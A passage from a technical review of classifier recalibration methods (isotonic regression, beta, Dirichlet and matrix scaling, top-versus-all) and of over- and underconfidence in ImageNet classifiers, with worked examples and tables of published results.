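Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by an average of 3.7%, almost as much as beta calibration (3.9%), but it slightly raised the log loss. A likely reason is that it gave some wrong probabilities of 0 or 1, which the log loss penalizes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

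The results behind these averages vary widely between classifiers. Recalibration generally improved the log loss of linear discriminant analysis, a simple classical method, but worsened it for CatBoost, a strong classifier built from decision trees. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), a follow-up, found the same split with Venn–Abers calibration, which helped one group of classifiers and hurt another. Beta calibration did about as well as Venn–Abers on the group that Venn–Abers helped.

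Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration examples out of the training data, so the recalibrated classifiers learned from fewer examples than the originals. This may explain some or all of the worse results, and they acknowledge that their design cannot separate its effect from that of recalibration. If a classifier is already well calibrated, the calibration examples may be more useful for training.

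### One function per class

With more than two classes, the usual approach is one-versus-rest, which fits a separate function $g_k$ to the probability of each class $k$ and then rescales the results to sum to one:

$$q_k = \frac{g_k(p_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} g_j(p_j)}$$

Before the division, the average of each $g_k$ over the calibration set equals the share of class $k$. The division breaks this match because each input has a different sum. Suppose a calibration set consists of two kinds of input in equal numbers:

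| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A, before | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Input B, before | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average, before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Input A, after | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Input B, after | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Average, after | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The average for class 1 was exactly right at 60% and is now almost 4 points too low.

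Even without the division, matching every class's frequency would not make average confidence equal accuracy. The confidence is the largest of the corrected probabilities, and a class is more likely to have the largest if its function overestimates its probability. This raises average confidence, especially with many classes and noisy functions.

The functions can be very noisy. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (Le Coz et al., 2024) used 25,000 calibration images for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so each function was fitted to only about 25 positive examples and almost 25,000 negative ones.

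Dirichlet calibration, which *Beyond temperature scaling* proposed, corrects all the probabilities together. It generalises beta calibration by replacing the beta distribution with the Dirichlet distribution, its counterpart for lists of probabilities that sum to one. In practice, the method takes the logarithm of every probability, multiplies the list by a matrix $W$, adds an intercept for each class and applies the softmax:

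$$q = \text{softmax}(W \ln p + c)$$

The output probabilities already sum to one, so they don't need a division that would change their averages. If the developer does not penalize the intercepts, the average probability of each class equals its share of the calibration set. As with two classes, this does not guarantee a confidence gap of zero. Berta and colleagues describe the method as matrix scaling with penalties against overfitting. It needs these penalties because it has 1,001,000 parameters on ImageNet.

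### Top-versus-all

Le Coz and colleagues replace the 1,000 one-versus-rest problems on ImageNet with a single problem, predicting whether the classifier is correct. Their method, top-versus-all, fits one function to the confidence, with "right" and "wrong" as the labels. Fitting the confidence this way is also what closes the gap with two classes. If a classifier's accuracy is 80%, the 25,000 calibration images give 20,000 right predictions and 5,000 wrong ones, so the fit has plenty of both.

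The table shows their results for ViT-B/16, an image classifier, on another 25,000 ImageNet images. All figures are averages over five random splits, and each gap is calculated with the accuracy after recalibration.

| Method | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 75.5% | 81.0% | −5.5 points | 5.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 84.8% | 81.0% | +3.8 points | 3.8% |
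| Dirichlet calibration | 85.3% | 81.0% | +4.3 points | 4.3% |
| Isotonic regression, one-versus-rest | 84.0% | 80.6% | +3.4 points | 3.4% |
| Isotonic regression, top-versus-all | 81.0% | 81.0% | 0.0 points | 0.8% |
| Beta calibration, one-versus-rest | 73.8% | 81.0% | −7.2 points | 7.4% |
| Beta calibration, top-versus-all | 81.2% | 81.0% | +0.2 points | 2.3% |

With top-versus-all, both methods almost eliminate the gap. The remaining 0.2 points are within the noise of a single split, which is about 0.35 points for samples of this size. With one-versus-rest, isotonic regression turns underconfidence into overconfidence, and beta calibration makes the underconfidence worse. The beta result is surprising because the curve for each class could have left the probabilities unchanged. The small number of positive examples and dividing the probabilities by their sum may both contribute.

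Le Coz and colleagues also applied top-versus-all to temperature scaling, choosing the temperature by the log loss for predicting whether the classifier was right. Average confidence fell from 84.8% to 82.6%, leaving a gap of +1.6 points. This is consistent with the argument about the intercept, since temperature scaling has no intercept.

Beta calibration's remaining ECE of 2.3% is much larger than its gap, so most of it consists of errors that cancel. The difference between ECE and gap is greater for RoBERTa, a language model tested on food reviews with three classes. After top-versus-all beta calibration on 78,741 reviews, average confidence and accuracy were both 90.0%, but the ECE was 4.3%, about half from overconfidence and half from underconfidence. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE to 0.3% on the same task. The calibration set was large, so the beta curve or the program that fitted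 it must have failed to capture the true relationship.

Top-versus-all is also much faster. For ViT-B/16, it reduced the fitting time from 917 seconds to 23 for beta calibration and from 61 seconds to one for isotonic regression. It still worked on a version of ImageNet with 10,450 classes, where isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.2% with top-versus-all and 2.1% with one-versus-rest.

One-versus-rest isotonic regression made ViT-B/16's confidence better at separating right predictions from wrong ones, which neither the gap nor the ECE measures. Before recalibration, a randomly chosen right prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 85.5% of the time. One-versus-rest raised this to 87.2% because it uses the probabilities of all classes. Top-versus-all left it at 85.5%, since a non-decreasing function of the confidence cannot reverse the order of two predictions. One-versus-rest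 also had the lowest Brier score overall in these experiments. It may therefore be the better choice for deciding which predictions to send to a human, even though its average confidence is too high.

Top-versus-all corrects only the confidence and discards the other probabilities. It would have nothing to correct in the skin classifier described earlier, which has the right confidence on average but greatly underestimates the probability of melanoma.

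## When does recalibration change accuracy?

Recalibration changes accuracy only if it changes which class has the highest probability for some inputs. Temperature scaling changes the confidence but keeps the top class, so accuracy stays the same. Isotonic regression and beta calibration sometimes change the top class, which can raise or lower accuracy.

A new label can correct a wrong prediction, spoil a right one or replace one wrong class with another. Replacing one wrong class with another has no effect on accuracy, so over $n$ test cases

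$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{corrected} - \text{spoiled}}{n}$$

If a method corrects 30 of 2,000 predictions and makes 20 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by 0.5 points. The standard error of this change is about √(30 + 20)/2000, or 0.35 points, because predictions that keep their label add no noise to the comparison.

### Methods that keep the predicted class

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes. Ensemble temperature scaling also keeps the order, because it averages three lists of probabilities, none of which reverses the order of two classes. In the *CalArena* experiments of Berta and colleagues, temperature scaling changed accuracy by an average of 0.00 points in six of the seven groups of experiments and by −0.01 points in the seventh, a large set of two-class problems with tabular data, possibly because of ties at exactly 50%.

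A method that corrects only the top confidence also leaves the predicted label unchanged. *When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) applies this approach to a device that supports the movements of people with tremor. A network predicts which of 21 kinds of action the user will perform next, and the device helps only if the network's confidence is high enough. Isotonic regression on the top confidence cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 40.3% to 3.9%.

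They state that recalibration does not change the predicted class, yet their results list an accuracy of 40.2% before recalibration, 39.9% after isotonic regression and 40.4% after Platt scaling. They do not explain the differences, which could arise if the label is computed again after recalibration. For example, if the top class's confidence falls from 45% to 38% while the runner-up stays at 40%, the runner-up becomes the predicted class. Developers can avoid this by storing the original label.

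### Moving the threshold between two classes

With two classes, recalibration usually corrects the probability of class 1 and gives the remainder to class 0. If the correction is an increasing function, it keeps the inputs in the same order, from least to most likely to belong to class 1. But it can move some of their probabilities across 50%, which changes the predicted class.

Platt scaling on the log-odds, with slope $a$ and intercept $c$, gives a corrected probability of 50% when the original probability is

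$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{c/a}}$$

With $a = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, this threshold is 38%. Every input with an original probability between 38% and 50% switches from class 0 to class 1. Without an intercept, the threshold stays at 50%.

In beta calibration, unequal values of $a$ and $b$ can also move the threshold. In the earlier example with $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $e^c = 1.5$, the threshold rises to 54.9%. The two score densities in that example are known, so the change in accuracy can be calculated. Accuracy rises from 81.3% to 81.6% because inputs with scores between 50% and 54.9% belong to class 0 more often than to class 1.

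*Mix-n-Match* counts Platt scaling and beta calibration as accuracy-preserving because their curves always rise. This is correct if the developer applies the same curve to the probability of every class and then rescales the results, but not for the usual two-class version, which corrects only one of the two probabilities.

Isotonic regression can also move the threshold. In the earlier case with five calibration examples, a threshold of 50% gives three correct predictions with the original scores and four with the fitted probabilities, whether a fitted probability of exactly 0.5 counts as class 0 or class 1.

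*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that isotonic regression never lowers accuracy on its own two-class calibration set. The fitted values cross 50% at a cut-off that makes as few errors on that set as any other, including the original. This guarantee does not extend to new data, because the best cut-off for a small calibration set may be a poor one for other data.

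### Separate functions for each class

With more than two classes, one-versus-rest recalibration can reorder the classes. Suppose a classifier gives an input these probabilities:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| After a separate function for each class | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| After rescaling | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

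The prediction changes from class 1 to class 2 because the class 2 function returns a higher value at 0.40 than the class 1 function returns at 0.45. This can happen even if all three functions are increasing. Rescaling divides all three values by 0.90, so it cannot cause or reverse the change.

The flip raises accuracy on such inputs from 39% to 47% if the rescaled probabilities are right, and lowers it from 45% to 40% if the original ones were right. The outcome depends on how well the calibration set determines each function, and the functions for rare classes are difficult to determine.

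Isotonic regression can also create ties. The function for each class is flat within each block, so two classes can easily get the same value, such as 0.40. A typical program then picks whichever class comes first in its list, even if the other class originally had a clearly higher probability.

### One isotonic function for all classes

*Mix-n-Match* proposes a version of isotonic regression that preserves accuracy. It has three steps:

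1. Pool the probabilities of all classes, each with a label of 1 if that class was the true one and 0 otherwise. With 5,000 calibration images and 100 classes, this gives 500,000 pairs.
2. Fit a single isotonic function $g$ to all the pairs.
3. Add a very small slope, $\hat g(p) = g(p) + \varepsilon p$, so that the function rises everywhere.

The recalibrated probability of class $k$ is then

$$q_k = \frac{\hat g(p_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\hat g(p_j)}$$

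If $p_1$ is larger than $p_2$, then $\hat g(p_1)$ is larger than $\hat g(p_2)$, and dividing both by the same sum preserves that order. If $g$ gives 0.38 at both 0.45 and 0.40, the small slope in $\hat g$ still leaves class 1 slightly ahead.

Pooling also reduces the need for calibration data. One-versus-rest isotonic regression needed 24 to 59 times as many calibration images on CIFAR-100, and 226 to 282 times as many on ImageNet, to match the ECE that the pooled function achieved with 128. However, a single function cannot correct an error specific to one class or raise accuracy. With 25,000 calibration images from ImageNet, the pooled function had a lower ECE than the one-versus-rest version for all four networks tested, but temperature scaling did slightly better.

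Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, point out that the pooled fit ignores the rescaling that follows it. They instead look for the function with the lowest log loss after rescaling. This problem is not convex, so they start from the pooled fit's blocks and try small random changes to one block at a time. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 21.0% before recalibration, 7.6% with the pooled fit and 4.9% with the new method.

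Accuracy rose from 75.48% to 75.51% with both functions, probably because recalibration gave some classes equal probabilities. Arad and Rosset allow such ties, since they require only that a class with a higher original probability never ends up with a lower one. *Mix-n-Match* adds its slope to prevent them.

### Vector and matrix scaling

Vector scaling gives each class its own factor $a_k$ and intercept $b_k$, while matrix scaling lets every logit affect every class:

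$$q^{\text{vector}}_k = \frac{e^{a_k z_k + b_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{a_j z_j + b_j}}, \qquad q^{\text{matrix}} = \text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

Both can change the prediction. In the photograph with logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, an intercept of 1.2 for dog raises its logit to 2.2, which changes the prediction from cat to dog. The same intercept applies to every photograph, so it helps accuracy if the network predicts dog too rarely. Matrix scaling can also correct confusions between particular classes, for example by lowering the logit for dog when the logit for fox is high.

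Matrix scaling is in effect a second classifier that uses the outputs of the first as its inputs. It can therefore improve accuracy, but it can also overfit like any other classifier. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* limits the overfitting by starting with temperature scaling and treating everything else as a correction to it. The weight matrix is

$$W = I + \text{diag}(v) + M$$

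where $I$ leaves the logits unchanged, $v$ adjusts the factor of each class and $M$ holds the effects of classes on one another. The fitting procedure adds separate penalties on $v$, $M$ and the intercepts to the log loss. The penalties grow with the number of parameters in a group and shrink as the calibration set grows. With few calibration examples, the method stays close to temperature scaling and changes few labels.

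The paper also gives a theoretical reason for using such flexible functions. If the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes have the same spread, matrix scaling is exactly the right correction for a softmax regression classifier. If the spreads differ, the correction also needs squares and products of the logits. That would take about $K^3$ parameters, so the paper does not test it.

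### Accuracy in CalArena

*CalArena*, by Berta and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence. Each of its nearly 2,000 experiments takes a trained classifier's saved predictions on one dataset and splits them into a calibration set and a test set. Most of the classifiers work with tabular data. Only 41 experiments use images: 13 with two classes, 20 with more classes and eight on ImageNet. No experiments use language models.

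Besides their main measure, the improvement in a proper score such as the Brier score, they report the change in accuracy, shown here in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Images, two classes | Images, more classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Beta calibration | +0.55 ± 0.49 | not tested | not tested |
| Isotonic regression | +0.14 ± 0.82 | +0.16 ± 0.26 | −1.01 ± 0.28 |
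| Centred isotonic regression | +0.20 ± 0.56 | +0.35 ± 0.26 | −0.51 ± 0.25 |
| Vector scaling | not tested | +0.62 ± 0.47 | −0.11 ± 0.11 |
| Matrix scaling | not tested | −4.39 ± 3.62 | not tested |
| Structured matrix scaling | not tested | +0.83 ± 0.48 | not tested |
| Histogram binning, equal numbers per bin | +0.69 ± 1.65 | −10.92 ± 8.73 | −73.73 ± 6.70 |

Structured matrix scaling raised accuracy by 0.83 points on average, while ordinary matrix scaling lowered it by 4.39. Both have the same number of parameters, so the difference in accuracy comes from the penalties. Neither appears in the ImageNet column because fitting about a million parameters was too slow.

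Berta and colleagues tested beta calibration only on two-class problems. On images, it gained 0.55 points, with an interval that barely excludes zero. But the 13 image experiments use only three datasets, and results on the same dataset tend to be similar, so the interval is probably too narrow. On the two groups of tabular problems, the average gains were 0.02 and 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

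Isotonic regression made little difference to accuracy except on ImageNet, where it lowered accuracy by one point. The centred version, which removes most ties by drawing straight lines between the middles of the blocks, lowered it by only half as much. Ties therefore seem to explain part of the loss, though the straight lines also make the functions smoother, which may have helped too.

Accuracy collapses after histogram binning on ImageNet because each bin holds far more images than a typical class has. Berta and colleagues used ten bins per class, each with a tenth of the calibration images. A typical class makes up only 0.1% of the images. Even if all of its images fall in the top bin, they are 1% of that bin, so the corrected probability is about 1%. On average, a test image falls in the top bin for 100 of the 1,000 classes. Those classes get nearly the same probability, so small differences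 between their bins decide the label.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) warn in *h-calibration* that recalibration methods that can reorder the classes often lower accuracy. The ImageNet results support this, but the gains from vector scaling and structured matrix scaling show that reordering can also help when the method has enough data or suitable penalties.

### Text classifiers with small calibration sets

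Arad and Rosset fill part of the gap that *CalArena* leaves for language models. They fine-tuned the pre-trained language models BERT and XLNet on 20 Newsgroups and on R52, a set of Reuters news articles in 52 topics. The table compares these models' accuracy with that of two image networks on CIFAR-100.

| Model and data | No recalibration | Isotonic, one-versus-rest | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
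|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, R52 | 95.90% | 94.61% | 95.95% | 94.71% |
| XLNet, R52 | 94.40% | 94.29% | 94.81% | 93.41% |
| BERT, 20 Newsgroups | 75.13% | 75.19% | 75.23% | 74.98% |
| XLNet, 20 Newsgroups | 75.36% | 75.34% | 75.13% | 74.45% |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-100 | 75.48% | 75.28% | 75.84% | 71.79% |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 77.27% | 77.11% | 77.28% | 73.88% |

Temperature scaling left all six accuracies unchanged. Matrix scaling lowered all six, by more than three points on CIFAR-100, which has the most classes.

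One-versus-rest isotonic regression lowered BERT's accuracy on R52 by 1.3 points, or about 25 of the 1,900 test articles. The calibration set had only about 600 articles, an average of 12 per topic. On 20 Newsgroups, with about 85 calibration posts per topic, the method made almost no difference to accuracy. The amount of data per class probably matters, but it can't be the only factor, since XLNet lost only 0.1 points on R52.

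### Refinement

The refinement loss, one of the two parts of the Brier score, measures how poorly a classifier tells cases apart. Recalibration cannot lower this loss because it cannot separate inputs that received the same probabilities.

If the recalibration function maps different lists of probabilities to different results, the refinement loss stays the same. *Mix-n-Match* proves that its pooled isotonic function has this property, so any fall in the expected Brier score equals the fall in calibration loss. But a function that maps different lists to the same result can increase the refinement loss.

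Suppose a two-class classifier makes half of its predictions with 95% confidence and the other half with 70%, and their accuracies are 90% and 60%. A developer can correct each group separately or put both into one bin:

| Recalibration | Confidence | ECE | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% and 70% | 7.5% | 0.330 | 0.343 |
| Each group separately | 90% and 60% | 0% | 0.330 | 0.330 |
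| One bin for both | 75% | 0% | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The single bin reduces the ECE to zero but makes the Brier score worse than without recalibration. Accuracy is 75% in all three rows, so it does not reflect the worse predictions either.

*CalArena* reports the same pattern. In its 832 two-class experiments with older kinds of tabular classifier, histogram binning with equal numbers per bin reduced the ECE by 2.4 points, more than the other 18 methods. But it also had the worst average Brier score, worse than no recalibration. On ImageNet, it lowered the ECE by 2.8 points but raised the Brier score by 0.65. Confidence had fallen along with accuracy, so the two still roughly matched.

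Isotonic regression also merges probabilities. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) describes it as adaptive binning and notes that zero calibration error does not show how the method affects performance. Isotonic regression usually loses less accuracy than histogram binning because it merges neighbouring examples only where their labels conflict with the order of their scores.

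Recalibration can raise accuracy without improving refinement. For inputs that receive the same list of probabilities, the most accurate label that can be chosen from the probabilities alone is the most common class among those inputs. A miscalibrated classifier may choose another class, as in the example with 0.45 and 0.40, and recalibration can correct that choice.

### What a change in accuracy does to the gap

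Recalibration changes the confidence gap by

$$\Delta\text{gap} = \Delta\text{average confidence} - \Delta\text{accuracy}$$

A recalibration method that changes predictions can shrink the gap between average confidence and accuracy by making the classifier less accurate. For example, if an underconfident classifier has an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 80%, a method that lowers its accuracy to 75% without changing average confidence brings the gap from −5 points to zero. If the classifier is overconfident, higher accuracy narrows the gap even if average confidence stays the same.

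Papers should therefore report accuracy after recalibration as well as the gap. In Le Coz and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, one-versus-rest isotonic regression left ViT-B/16 with a gap of +3.4 points. A reader who assumed accuracy had not changed would calculate a gap of only +3.0.

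## Which image classifiers are overconfident and which underconfident?

The convolutional networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were overconfident. Many later image classifiers are underconfident, but a network's design does not determine which it will be, because the same design can be overconfident with one set of weights and underconfident with another. The best-established cause of underconfidence is a training loss that discourages high confidence, such as label smoothing or the focal loss.

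### From ResNet to ConvNeXt

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that calibration would get worse as networks became larger and more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found no such general trend. The most accurate families were also among the best calibrated. One of them was the Vision Transformer (ViT), which applies a design from language models to patches of an image. Within most families, larger networks were more accurate but had a slightly higher expected calibration error (ECE).

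The temperature that best fits a network shows whether it is overconfident (above 1) or underconfident (below 1). Most of the networks tested had a best-fitting temperature slightly above 1 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they were slightly overconfident. The exception was EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was strongly underconfident.

Hekler and colleagues found underconfidence in newer networks. They tested six classifiers with published weights on 45,000 ImageNet images and kept another 5,000 for recalibration. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 9.4%. An older ViT was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of only 3.8%.

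ECE has no sign, so the reliability diagrams are needed to show whether each network is overconfident or underconfident. The three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were more accurate than their confidence implied. The older networks, ResNet, ViT and Swin (another transformer), showed the familiar overconfidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot be larger than the ECE, so ConvNeXt's average confidence was at least 76.8%, and close to that if it was underconfident at every confidence level.

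Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and ViT's to 2.1%, although ConvNeXt had been the worse calibrated of the two. ConvNeXt's sixfold improvement from a single temperature suggests that nearly all of its error was in one direction. Swin hardly improved, probably because much of its error came from overconfidence at some confidence levels and underconfidence at others. Pooled isotonic regression and a smooth spline curve, both more flexible than temperature scaling, did better on all six networks.

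Small differences in ECE between accurate networks should be interpreted cautiously. Minderer and colleagues compared temperature-scaled versions of BiT, a family of pretrained ResNets, and found that the number of bins determined whether the more accurate versions had a higher or lower ECE.

### Confidence gaps of 13 ImageNet classifiers

Ao and colleagues tested 13 networks with published weights, using half of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for recalibration and half for testing. They report a weighted class-wise score rather than the confidence gap, but they also list the shares of overconfident and underconfident classes and the average error in each group. The gap can be calculated from these figures because ImageNet's classes are almost equally large. For Swin, 85.8% of the classes were underconfident by an average of 11.6 points and 14.2% were overconfident by an average of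 9.2 points, which gives a gap of −8.6 points.

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Gap | ECE after temperature scaling | Gap after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer | 79.3% | 17.4% | −16.4 | 8.9% | −2.2 |
| EfficientNet | 75.6% | 14.5% | −14.5 | 14.4% | −13.0 |
| Swin | 84.4% | 8.7% | −8.6 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| CoaT | 80.7% | 7.6% | −7.6 | 3.0% | +0.2 |
| DeiT | 81.3% | 6.4% | −6.4 | 3.3% | +1.5 |
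| BEiT | 85.9% | 5.7% | −5.8 | 4.2% | −0.6 |
| CrossViT | 81.9% | 5.2% | −5.2 | 2.8% | +1.1 |
| CaiT | 83.0% | 3.6% | −1.4 | 3.1% | +1.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 83.5% | 3.6% | +0.2 | 3.4% | +1.4 |
| ViT | 83.3% | 2.2% | +1.8 | 0.9% | −0.4 |
| DenseNet121 | 71.8% | 3.0% | +3.0 | 1.4% | +0.3 |
| VGG16 | 69.9% | 3.3% | +3.1 | 1.8% | +0.3 |
| ResNet34 | 71.2% | 4.0% | +4.0 | 1.6% | +0.5 |

With 25,000 test images, the standard error of each gap is at most about 0.3 points, so only ConvNeXt's original gap is indistinguishable from zero. ConvNeXt is also the only network whose weighted score (−0.29) has a different sign from its gap. For most of the others, the gap and the ECE are almost equal in size, so each of these networks erred in the same direction at nearly every confidence level.

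The three oldest designs, at the bottom of the table, were all overconfident. The underconfident networks were mostly transformers, but EfficientNet, a convolutional network, was also underconfident, and ViT, a transformer, was slightly overconfident.

After temperature scaling, average confidence was within 1.5 percentage points of accuracy for 11 of the 13 networks, and eight of those 11 were slightly overconfident. These results do not support Ao and colleagues' conclusion that temperature scaling "over-calibrates" many networks. They based it on more than half of the classes being underconfident after scaling, but the overconfident classes had larger errors.

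EfficientNet's ECE barely moved after temperature scaling, even though the model started out underconfident by 14.5 points and a temperature below 1 should have corrected most of that. Ao and colleagues do not explain why. Their program evidently allowed temperatures below 1, since Swin's ECE could not otherwise have fallen from 8.7% to 2.1%. There was also little overconfidence to prevent a correction, because EfficientNet's ECE of 14.4% and gap of −13.0 points imply less than one point of it. With almost every prediction underconfident, a lower temperature would also have reduced the log loss. Their own variant of the method, which adjusts the temperature for each class, reduced the ECE to 1.4%. The most likely explanation is a failed search for the temperature or an error in the published table, rather than a limit of temperature scaling.

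Ao and colleagues also trained the three older designs on smaller datasets, where overconfidence was usually much larger. DenseNet121 had a gap of +3 points on ImageNet but about +13 on Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), +15 on CIFAR-100 and +11 on CIFAR-10. This fits Guo and colleagues' explanation that a network keeps raising its confidence even after it classifies nearly all its training images correctly, a point it reaches more easily with fewer images. But the training settings also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

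### Opposite results for the same design

Results for several networks differ between studies. Hekler and colleagues found ConvNeXt clearly underconfident, while Ao and colleagues found almost no gap. Swin was in the overconfident group in the first study but underconfident by 8.6 points in the second. Le Coz and colleagues measured a gap of −5.5 points for ViT-B/16, the version of ViT that Hekler and colleagues used.

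The two groups probably tested different weights, since the accuracies differ too. For example, Hekler and colleagues' ConvNeXt was 2.7 points more accurate than Ao and colleagues'. A developer therefore can't tell from the architecture alone whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and has to measure the gap for the weights in use.

### Label smoothing

If label smoothing has strength $\varepsilon$ and the true probability of the most likely class is $\eta$, a network that fits the smoothed labels perfectly has a confidence of

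$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With 1,000 classes and label smoothing of strength 0.1, a true probability of 90% becomes a confidence of 81%. This makes the network underconfident by design, although real networks also overfit, which raises their confidence.

Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet several times with different amounts of label smoothing. More smoothing lowered confidence, and a ResNet behaved similarly. Some smoothed networks had the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but the unsmoothed network had the lowest afterwards, in line with most of Wang and colleagues' results. Minderer and colleagues therefore recommend training without label smoothing and fitting a temperature afterwards. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family in their main comparison trained with label smoothing. This may explain its underconfidence, but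 they did not retrain the family without smoothing.

Ao and colleagues compared several losses on a ResNet50, using model weights from an earlier study. Whether each model is listed below as overconfident or underconfident depends on the sign of their weighted score, which usually but not always matches the sign of the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

| Training loss | Tiny-ImageNet: ECE | Tiny-ImageNet: direction | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-10: direction |
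|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard log loss | 3.8% | Overconfident | 6.5% | Overconfident |
| Label smoothing | 3.1% | Underconfident | 2.8% | Overconfident |
| Margin-based label smoothing | 1.9% | Underconfident | 1.5% | Overconfident |
| Focal loss | 3.1% | Underconfident | 3.8% | Underconfident |

On Tiny-ImageNet, label smoothing lowered the ECE by only 0.7 points because it replaced overconfidence with almost as much underconfidence. On CIFAR-10, where the original overconfidence was larger, label smoothing reduced it without causing underconfidence. Whether label smoothing makes a network underconfident therefore depends on how overconfident the network would be without it.

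### Focal loss

For an example whose true class has probability $p$,

$$\text{focal loss} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

With $\gamma = 0$ it is the log loss. With a larger $\gamma$, the network gains little by raising a probability that is already high. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2021) that the focal loss is not a proper score for any $\gamma$ above zero. If a network minimises it perfectly on unlimited data and outputs the probabilities $q_k$, the true probabilities are

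$$\eta_k = \frac{h(q_k)}{\sum_j h(q_j)}, \qquad h(v) = \frac{v}{(1-v)^{\gamma} - \gamma(1-v)^{\gamma-1}\,v\ln v}$$

Suppose there are two classes and $\gamma = 2$. When the ideal network outputs 70%, $h(0.7)$ is about 2.92 and $h(0.3)$ about 0.30, so the true probability is 2.92/3.22, or about 91%. The network is underconfident by 21 points on such inputs. The theorem shows that with two classes it is underconfident on every input except those where the true probability is exactly 50% or 100%.

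With more classes, the ideal network is still underconfident whenever its confidence is between 50% and 100%. At very low confidence, which is possible only with many classes, it is overconfident instead. For $\gamma = 2$, the theorem's two thresholds are about 30% and 10%. Unless all the classes with non-zero probability are tied, the network is underconfident above the first threshold and overconfident below the second. Between the thresholds, it can err either way.

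The function $h$ is strictly increasing, so the focal loss does not change which class the ideal network predicts. In principle, the formula could also recalibrate the probabilities without calibration data. But a real network trained on a limited number of images may be overconfident for other reasons, and the formula would then raise its confidence further. The theorem shows that the focal loss lowers the ideal network's confidence, and the ResNet50 comparison shows that this effect can be strong enough to turn overconfidence into underconfidence.

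### Mixup and large-scale pretraining

The evidence for other possible causes is weaker. Mixup trains on blended labels, so it should lower confidence as label smoothing does. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Mixup substantially improves calibration. Lower confidence would have this effect on a network that starts out overconfident, but the finding does not show that Mixup alone can make a network underconfident.

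Many recent networks are pretrained on a very large collection of images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and found that the number of images had little consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% for a small BiT, and 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36% for a larger one. The number of images also had little consistent effect when they kept the number of training steps fixed. Longer pretraining mattered slightly. For the larger BiT, it cut the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised the ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

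These experiments do not rule out pretraining as a cause of underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes most of any gap between average confidence and accuracy, so an ECE measured afterwards is little evidence of whether pretraining had raised or lowered average confidence.

Hekler and colleagues list network design, pretraining data, augmentation (altering the training images) and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence they found. They did not test these factors separately, and their six networks differ in several of them at once. Minderer and colleagues suspect that design matters, because the best calibrated families were ViT and MLP-Mixer, which do not rely on convolutions. This is also a conjecture, which they reached by ruling out network size and the amount of pretraining.

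Self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels, also has no clear effect on whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Minderer and colleagues found that SimCLR, a ResNet pretrained this way, had a higher calibration error than equally accurate models pretrained with labels. BEiT and EVA, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images, were underconfident after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning used labels, so it may have caused the underconfidence.

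### Fine-tuning on medical images

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on four medical tasks: breast ultrasound (780 images), chest X-rays (5,586), photographs of skin lesions (10,015) and retinal scans (109,309). They first trained only a new classification layer, then trained all layers, changing the early ones less.

The ranking from ImageNet did not hold on the four medical tasks. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and had a lower ECE than the two transformers on all four. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit the fine local patterns in medical images, but they did not test this. They report the ECE but not the direction of the error, so their results do not show whether ConvNeXt remained underconfident on these tasks.

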